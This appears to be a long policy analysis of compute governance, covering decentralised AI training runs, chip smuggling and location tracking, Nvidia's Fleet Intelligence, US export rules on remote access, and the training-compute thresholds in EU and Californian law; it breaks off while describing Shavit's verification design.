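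Splitting training among more participants produces a somewhat worse model for the same computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had roughly the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued to 10,000 participants, they would need about six times as many FLOP to match ordinary training, though nobody has tested this at that scale. A run that reached a FLOP threshold this way would then produce a weaker model than ordinary training with the same FLOP.

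### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mostly consumer and workstation cards |

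(The figure for Covenant-72B comes from the 6 × parameters × tokens formula.)

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest by computation. On several standard tests, it roughly matches Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model. 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but it compares the models by parameters rather than computation.

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation set as the European threshold. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold, so internet runs would catch up after about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. A network as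 fast as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the European threshold but far below frontier training runs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic, calling the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It says that such training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling. But Covenant-72B is weak evidence that home computers are the problem, because its participants used B200s, data-centre chips that ordinary monitoring proposals would cover.

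Pluralis-8B is a better test. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the model into seven stages so that each machine had to hold only a few layers. The machines passed compressed results from stage to stage, and those on the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, 55% of them with a 4090 or 5090, and about 60 were connected at any time.

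Many of these machines were probably servers rather than home computers. To join, a machine needed at least 80 GB of main memory, which excludes most gaming PCs, and the median machine had 504 GB, which is normal for a server. Pluralis, the company behind the run, also supplied 44 machines of its own and ran the first and last stages entirely on them.

The run also had an operator, Pluralis, whose server decided who could join, checked that participants were running unmodified software and could refuse to renew their access. Machines reported their GPU utilisation and network use to the company. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. A regulator could have approached either company. Future networks may remove this dependence on a central company, as some developers intend.

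The chips in Pluralis-8B ran at about 22% of their peak speed, judging by the reported number of tokens per unit of pooled computing power. At that rate, the run in the earlier calculation would need about 70,000 cards instead of 50,000. It would also be about 3,000 times larger than Pluralis-8B, and nobody knows whether the method works at that size.

Reinforcement learning may suit home hardware better, because participants can generate answers separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with answers from more than 800 machines, and generating the answers took four times as much computation as updating the model. A rule that excludes consumer cards could therefore miss a growing part of the total computation used for training, although the machines that update the model would still need much more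 memory.

Large companies may also start organising home hardware themselves. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* describes a system that would find idle GPUs from readings such as power, temperature and memory use, then give them small pieces of a training job. Microsoft has not announced a product, but if it ran such a system, it would know what every participating card was doing.

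### Gaming cards in data centres

Some 5090s are in clouds rather than homes. Rahman and Tajdari rented theirs from a cloud provider, and many small providers offer gaming cards because the cards cost much less than AI chips.

In late 2017, Nvidia tried to discourage the use of its GeForce gaming cards in data centres by changing the licence for the driver they need. The new terms forbid using the driver in data centres, except for blockchain processing. No technical barrier enforces this, so the cards work the same way in a data centre as in a home computer. Nvidia would have to find out about a violation and decide to act on it.

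The card's hardware limits are a stronger deterrent to large training runs. The 5090 has no NVLink, so cards in a server communicate through ordinary expansion slots, at up to about 128 GB per second compared with 900 for an H100. The 5090 also has less than half the H100's memory. A data centre full of 5090s could serve or fine-tune small models cheaply, but most frontier developers would have little reason to build one.

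US export rules from October 2023 restrict sales to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of where they will be used and even if they are made for games. The 4090 scores about 5,300 and the 5090 about 6,700. Nvidia responded with the 4090 D and 5090 D, versions for China that stay just under the limit. The limit applies to each card, so a buyer could partly make up for slower cards by buying more. It also does nothing about smuggled cards.

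### The 2021 mining limiter

Nvidia once tried to make consumer cards detect a particular job and slow it down. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. At the same time, it began selling separate chips for miners. In May, it extended the limiter to newly made units of three faster cards.

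Miners recovered part of the lost speed in 2021 and the rest by May 2022, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining.

The limiter had advantages that a similar limit on AI training would lack. All Ethereum miners ran the same calculation, which was very different from those in games. Training programs vary much more, and they share most of their arithmetic with inference and with the neural networks in modern games. A limiter that slowed all matrix multiplication would also slow these games, which it was meant to leave unaffected.

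Mining was harder to control in other ways. A miner can profit from a single card, so millions of owners had a reason to remove the limit, and once one person found a method, everyone could copy it. A large training run needs thousands of cards working together, which leaves other evidence, such as network traffic and an organiser. Miners also risked little, because mining was legal in most countries and nobody inspected their cards.

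A data-centre operator under a monitoring agreement could face inspections and penalties, and attestation might reveal changes to the firmware. The limiter's failure is therefore only weak evidence against monitoring in data centres. It is much stronger evidence against relying on an automatic limit in millions of privately owned cards, especially if their owners can make money by removing it.

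## Keeping track of where chips are

Data centres have far fewer owners than home computers do, but inspectors can measure only the chips they know about, so they need an inventory first.

A US criminal case suggests how many chips could go untracked. In March 2026, prosecutors alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). They also alleged that about $510 million of this equipment went to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If a server with eight GPUs cost $350,000, which is a guess, that would be about 11,700 GPUs. If they were H100s running at 34% of peak speed, they could complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the European threshold.

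### Sales records, registers and estimates

The simplest inventory is the chip maker's list of sales. It names the first buyer, often a server manufacturer rather than the company that will use the chips. The manufacturer may sell to a distributor, and the distributor to a cloud company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any and attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

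Counting chips after delivery doesn't necessarily show whether they have been diverted, because even an accurate count only shows where they were on the day of the visit. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, has been under US and Singaporean investigation for more than a year over suspected diversion, which it denies. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends its dealings with the company and says Nvidia had counted all its GPUs there. But Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Huang told senators that it did so after inspections were blocked. He said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating.

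A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and address, and the owner would have to report every later sale, move or disposal. A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

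Outside researchers can estimate the total number of chips from chip makers' revenue and typical prices. These estimates show who owns most of the world's computing power, but they are too rough to reveal a hidden data centre. A 1% error in Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, more than five times the roughly 38,000 H100s that are enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Researchers also found no owner for about 4.5 million chips. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has looked into, but researchers can't confirm that from the estimates.

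### Locating a chip by signal delay

An inspector can check a chip's location from a distance by timing its replies. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a fast reply must come from somewhere near:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a trusted server in Singapore:

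1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server receives the reply after 8 milliseconds and checks the signature.
4. The signal had at most 4 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is no more than 800 km away.

The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. Mainland China is farther away, so the test rules out both, but the chip could be anywhere in Singapore or in large parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Trusted servers in other cities would narrow the area, though probably not to one building.

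Delays can only loosen the limit. If the reply took 25 milliseconds because of a roundabout cable route, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, and Hainan would be within range. The chip might still be in Kuala Lumpur, but the test would no longer prove it. The time the chip spends signing has the same effect, adding 100 km to the limit for every millisecond. An operator can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. (Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who wanted to allow for a radio link would raise the 800 km to 1,200 km, which is still well short of Hainan.)

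The method fails if someone copies the secret key, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign replies for a chip in China. Researchers copied some servers' keys in 2025.

It also works only on chips that are switched on and connected. There would be no reply from a chip in a warehouse, a broken chip, or a smuggled chip in a data centre with no outside connection. An inspector could set a deadline for replies and visit the sites that miss it. If 1% of 100,000 chips were not replying at any time, the inspector would have to account for 1,000 chips by hand.

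Visits and signals work better together. Prosecutors in the March case allege that the defendants used replica servers to fool inspectors. A replica may pass a visual check, but it can't correctly sign a random number because it lacks a genuine key.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, already collects some of the necessary information. The operator installs an open-source program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads telemetry from the GPUs, the links between them and the network, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change the server's settings, and operators can read its code or save sample output to see what it collects.

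On some chips the service also uses attestation, in which Nvidia's servers check signed reports daily or on demand. The service began covering Nvidia's older A100, L40 and L40S chips in version 1.4, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*.

| Chip generation | Telemetry | Attestation through the service |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace (A100, L40, L40S) | Since version 1.4 | No |
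| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (such as the B200) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The H100, a very common AI chip, can produce signed reports, but Fleet Intelligence does not use them. Its inventory of H100s therefore relies on unsigned readings from a server that the operator controls.

Location is the least clear part of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service. The service sorts servers into "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers create the zones and assign servers to them by hand, so a zone only records where the customer says a server is. Since version 1.4.1 the agent has set the zones, but the release notes do not explain how it determines them. Exame cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can indicate which country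 it is in. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said how it will verify locations during audits.

Customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature would reveal any later change to the report, but it does not prove that the readings were accurate when they left the server.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

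Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The software became generally available in May 2026.

In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so companies have a strong reason to join. According to Tom's Hardware, the service was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to join.

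On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that they will have to disclose where their chips are for US government audits. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports no penalties for companies that do not comply, and Nvidia has not given a starting date.

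The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is less than half the number in the Colossus 1 data centre, and about 0.5% of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents if each covered GPU counts as one H100. If they were all B200s, the share would still be only about 1%. The share should rise as the requirement takes effect. For comparison, the US government approved exports of up to 70,000 Blackwell chips to two Gulf companies in a single announcement (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

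The companies most likely to hide chips are the least likely to install the agent on every server. An operator with 1,000 servers could enrol 900 and not disclose the rest. Nvidia would notice only by comparing the enrolled chips with its sales records or by visiting the operator.

### What the service could reveal about workloads

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service records GPU utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and clock speed, which are most of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used. Jacobs also lists memory traffic, short power spikes and the performance of links between chips. Nvidia presents the service as a tool for finding faults, saving power and spotting idle GPUs, and does not advertise any way to tell training from inference. The service's agent does not collect customers' code or data.

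How much this reveals depends on how often the agent takes readings. The classifier used one reading per second. Readings taken once a minute would miss the short cycles of training, but they would still show weeks of high power and steady memory use on thousands of GPUs. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, so someone with access could look back over a whole 90-day run.

Such data would be useful to regulators, but also to competitors. It would not show who is running a job, because a neocloud's customers can use its chips from another country. The US issued rules on remote access in November 2026 partly for this reason.

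### China's objections

The Chinese government has treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips.

Nvidia says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This is compatible with Fleet Intelligence, which is software that the customer installs. The code for its agent is published, so a suspicious customer can check what the agent sends. However, that code does not show what the chip's mostly secret firmware does, so a Chinese buyer still has to trust Nvidia about the firmware.

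### The US chip-security bills

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The department could choose among four kinds:

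- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- signal checks using a trusted server
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. It also does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes.

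Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also estimates that, under the law's deadlines, improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after it takes effect.

The chip industry mainly objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's supporters, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Since Nvidia now requires some of its own customers to use tracking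 software, it is hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, although a system that resists a dishonest operator is much harder to build.

The bill concerns the location of chips rather than their use. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July of that year, mentions studying "workload verification methods". The June 2026 amendment does not mention them, though the department could still study other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

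On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

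According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their reports. The bill still needed a vote in the House. An employee could report chips that no signal check can find, such as those that are switched off, disconnected or missing from every register.

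## Laws that depend on how GPUs are used

The tracking bills deal with where chips are. Other rules apply only when someone offers enough computing power to a certain kind of customer, or puts enough computation into one model. None of the rules below requires anyone to measure what the chips are doing.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fact that triggers it | Who has to know it | How they find out |
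|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access | In force | Capacity offered to companies from restricted countries | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Adding up chips and checking customers |
| Its exclusion for recommender systems | In force | Kind of job | Whoever claims the exclusion | Asking the customer |
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP used to train a model | The developer | Its own estimate |
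| California's frontier AI law | In force | More than 10^26 operations used to train a model | The developer | Its own estimate |
| New York's frontier AI law | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same | The developer | Its own estimate |
| 2023 US executive order | Rescinded | Training computation, or the speed of a cluster | The developer or the cluster's owner | Its own estimate |
| 2024 US proposal for cloud providers | Never adopted | A foreign customer training a large model | The cloud provider | Its own judgement |

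### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US AI chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. BIS concluded that export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity, and repeated that conclusion in 2014. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of US AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

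BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the gap. BIS released the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it applies now although the public can still comment until January 2027. (Its text has "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order.)

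Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to some foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts too.

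Suppose a Malaysian data centre orders 800 H100s to rent to a film studio whose parent company is in Shanghai. At 15,832 TPP each, the chips add up to about 12.7 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. It makes no difference that the studio only wants to render films. If the studio took 750 chips, the total would be just under 11.9 million and the supplier would not need a licence under this part of the rule, even if the studio secretly trained a language model. (Malaysia is one of five countries for which BIS now requires a licence anyway, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.)

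The threshold also does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 800 H100s for an afternoon gives a customer access to the same aggregate TPP as renting them for a year, and idle chips count in full.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so operators cannot stay under the threshold just by dividing the chips between buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. A customer who rents 400 from each of two unconnected companies probably would not, although developers can now train a model over slow links between separate sites.

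Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also point out that it is unclear whether the rule requires an operator to combine separate customers' capacity. If two unrelated Chinese companies each use 500 H100s, each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but their combined 15.8 million is over it, so an operator could measure both customers' capacity perfectly and still not know whether it needs a licence.

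According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. The Shanghai-owned studio could rent the same 800 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule.

### What a supplier has to know

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask. Before selling to a foreign data centre, it has to:

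1. obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers;
2. make sure that these checks cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from restricted countries;
3. treat a refusal or inability to answer as a red flag, which counts as knowledge unless the supplier resolves it before the sale.

If the supplier then ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient in writing that a later change of use may require one. This notice is needed because the customer may change long after delivery. If the Malaysian data centre first rents its chips to a local bank and later to the Shanghai-owned studio, BIS treats this as a "transfer", although no chip has moved. The operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

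The rule depends mainly on computing capacity and who the customer is, but the kind of job matters in one case. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also means to cover a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a company from a restricted one, helps to train them, or provides models to it. A Singaporean start-up with 800 H100s could therefore bring its data centre under the rule by training a model for a Chinese bank. The chips would behave the same way if the client were a Japanese bank, so only the start-up's contracts would reveal the difference, and the data centre ordinarily has no reason to see them.

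*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, advises data centres and their lenders to get statements from customers about their intended use, including model training, and to secure the right to audit them. It also advises tracking the computing power allocated to each group of related customers. A cloud company can track computing power from billing records, but it relies on customers to say how they intend to use it.

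### Existing services and older contracts

The rule has no exemption for existing customers. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from restricted countries has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and BIS decides each case individually. An operator that continued the service after that date without a licence would face "future export restrictions".

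BIS did not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. BIS also did not specify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator renting 700 H100s to Chinese customers may therefore be unsure whether it has to do anything.

Some companies may also have broken the rules under older contracts. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a company from a restricted country was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its "total compute". It advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

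The 50% test depends on a share of compute, so it could cover a data centre far below the new threshold. The result also depends on whether BIS takes "total compute" to mean capacity or actual use. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 of a data centre's 1,000 GPUs and keeps them busy all day, while other customers use the remaining 600 half the time. The Chinese company has 40% of the capacity but accounts for 57% of the busy GPU-hours. The operator can calculate the share of capacity from its leases, but it needs readings from the chips to calculate the share of actual use.

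It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it this power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A company that is refused a licence may well challenge BIS's authority in court.

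### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS requires no licence if the customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. Its reason is that this use poses less of a threat to national security. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the system must exist solely to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and must do so using people's behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. A system does not qualify if it generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or contains a model built to do so.

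The last condition could exclude many ordinary recommenders. If an online shop uses a language model to process product descriptions before ranking the products, its system contains a model that can generate text, even if the shop never uses it to do so.

To use the exclusion, a company sends BIS a report with the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made. The report does not include readings from the chips. A false report would break export law, but BIS would need another source of information to discover that it was false.

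Checking the claim from hardware would be difficult. Training a recommender updates parameters, as training a language model does, so an inspector would need to tell the two apart. Many recommenders use lookup tables heavily, which might help, but the main tests of classifiers for regulators have focused on separating training from inference and from work unrelated to AI. The customer could also switch to another job at night and would then lose the exclusion, which requires exclusive use.

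The result is odd if the aim is to stop the training of powerful models. A Chinese-owned video app can rent thousands of H100s to train its recommender after someone files a report, while the Shanghai-owned film studio needs a licence for 800. Yet rendering differs from language-model training much more than recommender training does, and would be easier to verify.

Even companies that clearly qualify have reason to be careful. Katten notes that BIS, in its introduction to the rule, says operators serving recommender systems have 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exclusion in the rule itself. Katten recommends confirming that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

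### What legally counts as training

Some duties in the EU AI Act depend on how much computation was used to train a model, regardless of who owns the developer or how many chips it rented. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must test it for systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

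The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

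The explanatory text of the Act counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's law, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. The difference can be large. Suppose a developer does the following:

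1. It pre-trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. Some of those tokens are synthetic. A 400-billion-parameter model wrote 4.5 trillion of them, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which adds 3.6 × 10^24.
3. In reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens and trains on each of them once. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that adds 5.6 × 10^23.

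| Part of the work | FLOP | Counts in the EU | Named in California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^24 |

The synthetic data takes the model over the European threshold. If the same 400-billion-parameter model had written those tokens for paying customers, they presumably would not count, because nobody generated them to improve a model, although the chips would have done the same work. (The model is far below California's threshold on either count.)

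Classification under the Commission's guidelines also depends on what the model can do. A model is probably general-purpose under the guidelines if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model could take ten times as much computation to train and still not count as general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task. A regulator with a perfect measurement of training computation would therefore still need to know what kind of model the developer had trained.

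When a company modifies another company's model, the guidelines normally treat it as a developer, with a developer's responsibilities, only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A hobbyist fine-tuning that model on one graphics card would use far less. California's law similarly covers only developers who themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP.

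California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53. The act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws count integer operations as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid them by switching to integer arithmetic.

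These laws leave the calculation to the developer, which has the best records but also the most to gain from a low figure, especially if its total is close to the threshold. The Commission can demand documents and question the estimate, but has no measurements of its own to check it against.

### The earlier US rules

The 2023 US executive order had separate triggers for training runs and computing clusters. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the second, anyone who acquired a cluster in one data centre, with very fast connections and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, had to report its location and size. That peak takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or about 51,000 at their 8-bit speed. The November 2026 rule applies at roughly 758 chips.

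President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This is the clearest example of a rule based on the kind of job, because a cloud company would have had to recognise the training and then judge what the model might be able to do. The department never finalised the proposal, so no equivalent rule makes US cloud companies identify their customers, even though chip suppliers now have to ask about a Malaysian data centre's customers.

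BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also covered both computing capacity and training. It extended controls on chips and added a control on the parameters of certain advanced, unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Buyers in many countries could obtain up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new remote-access threshold. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

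### Capacity or use as the trigger

A rule based on capacity is much easier to check. An inspector can count the chips, look up their TPP and read the leases without seeing a customer's code or data. The count is available before a job starts, so the government can refuse a licence instead of discovering a training run after it has finished. A capacity rule also covers both training and inference, so disguising training as inference would not change the result. This coverage is useful to BIS because it is worried about companies running advanced models as well as training them.

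But rules based on computing capacity cover many users whom nobody is worried about. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, complained that the Diffusion Rule applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". Under the November rule, a drug company with a Chinese parent would need a licence to simulate proteins on 800 H100s. It might get one, but it would have to wait and pay legal costs.

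The threshold is also low for a rule aimed at frontier training. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 34% of their 16-bit peak would take about 12 years to complete 10^26 FLOP. A higher threshold would exempt more film studios and drug companies, but it would also let Chinese companies rent larger clusters without a licence, and these companies could combine several clusters.

TPP is also an imperfect measure of useful capacity. Either 223 B300s or 758 H100s reach the threshold, but if the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, the B300s have a third less total 16-bit speed. A developer training in 16-bit numbers would then reach the legal limit with less usable computing power by choosing the newer chip.

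A rule based on use could exempt the drug company and the studio. The European and Californian laws already do, since neither rendering a film nor simulating a protein trains a general-purpose model. If the concern is powerful AI, it makes sense to regulate the people who build it. But someone then has to establish what the chips are doing. Classifiers still make too many mistakes to decide legal cases on their own, and a developer's declaration is weak evidence when telling the truth would bring new duties. An operator can also switch to a different kind of job in a minute, while moving 800 chips takes at least a few days and leaves records.

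It seems better to decide who has to answer questions by their GPU capacity, and to excuse some of them based on how they use it. Customers who want an exemption then have to prove they qualify, and the regulator does not have to classify every job in the country. The recommender exclusion already works this way, but BIS accepts a report without any measurements. It would be reasonable to ask for some evidence of the job as well, and to offer the same exemption to studios and scientists who can provide it.

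## What a complete monitoring system would need

To rule out a secret training run, an inspector has to find the chips, check what operators declare about them, and account for any chip time the declarations leave out. No single sensor or record covers all of this, so researchers have designed systems that combine several.

### Shavit's design

Many of these systems build on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to check large training runs without watching every chip:

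1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and saved copies of the model that someone would need to repeat it.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to point to a declared run that produced it. Inspectors can repeat parts of that run on a cluster that both sides trust.

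A hash that matches no declared run is evidence of undeclared training. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onwards, because they can't sample a chip that isn't on their list.

Sampling works because a large run needs many chips, and finding one of them is enough to expose it:

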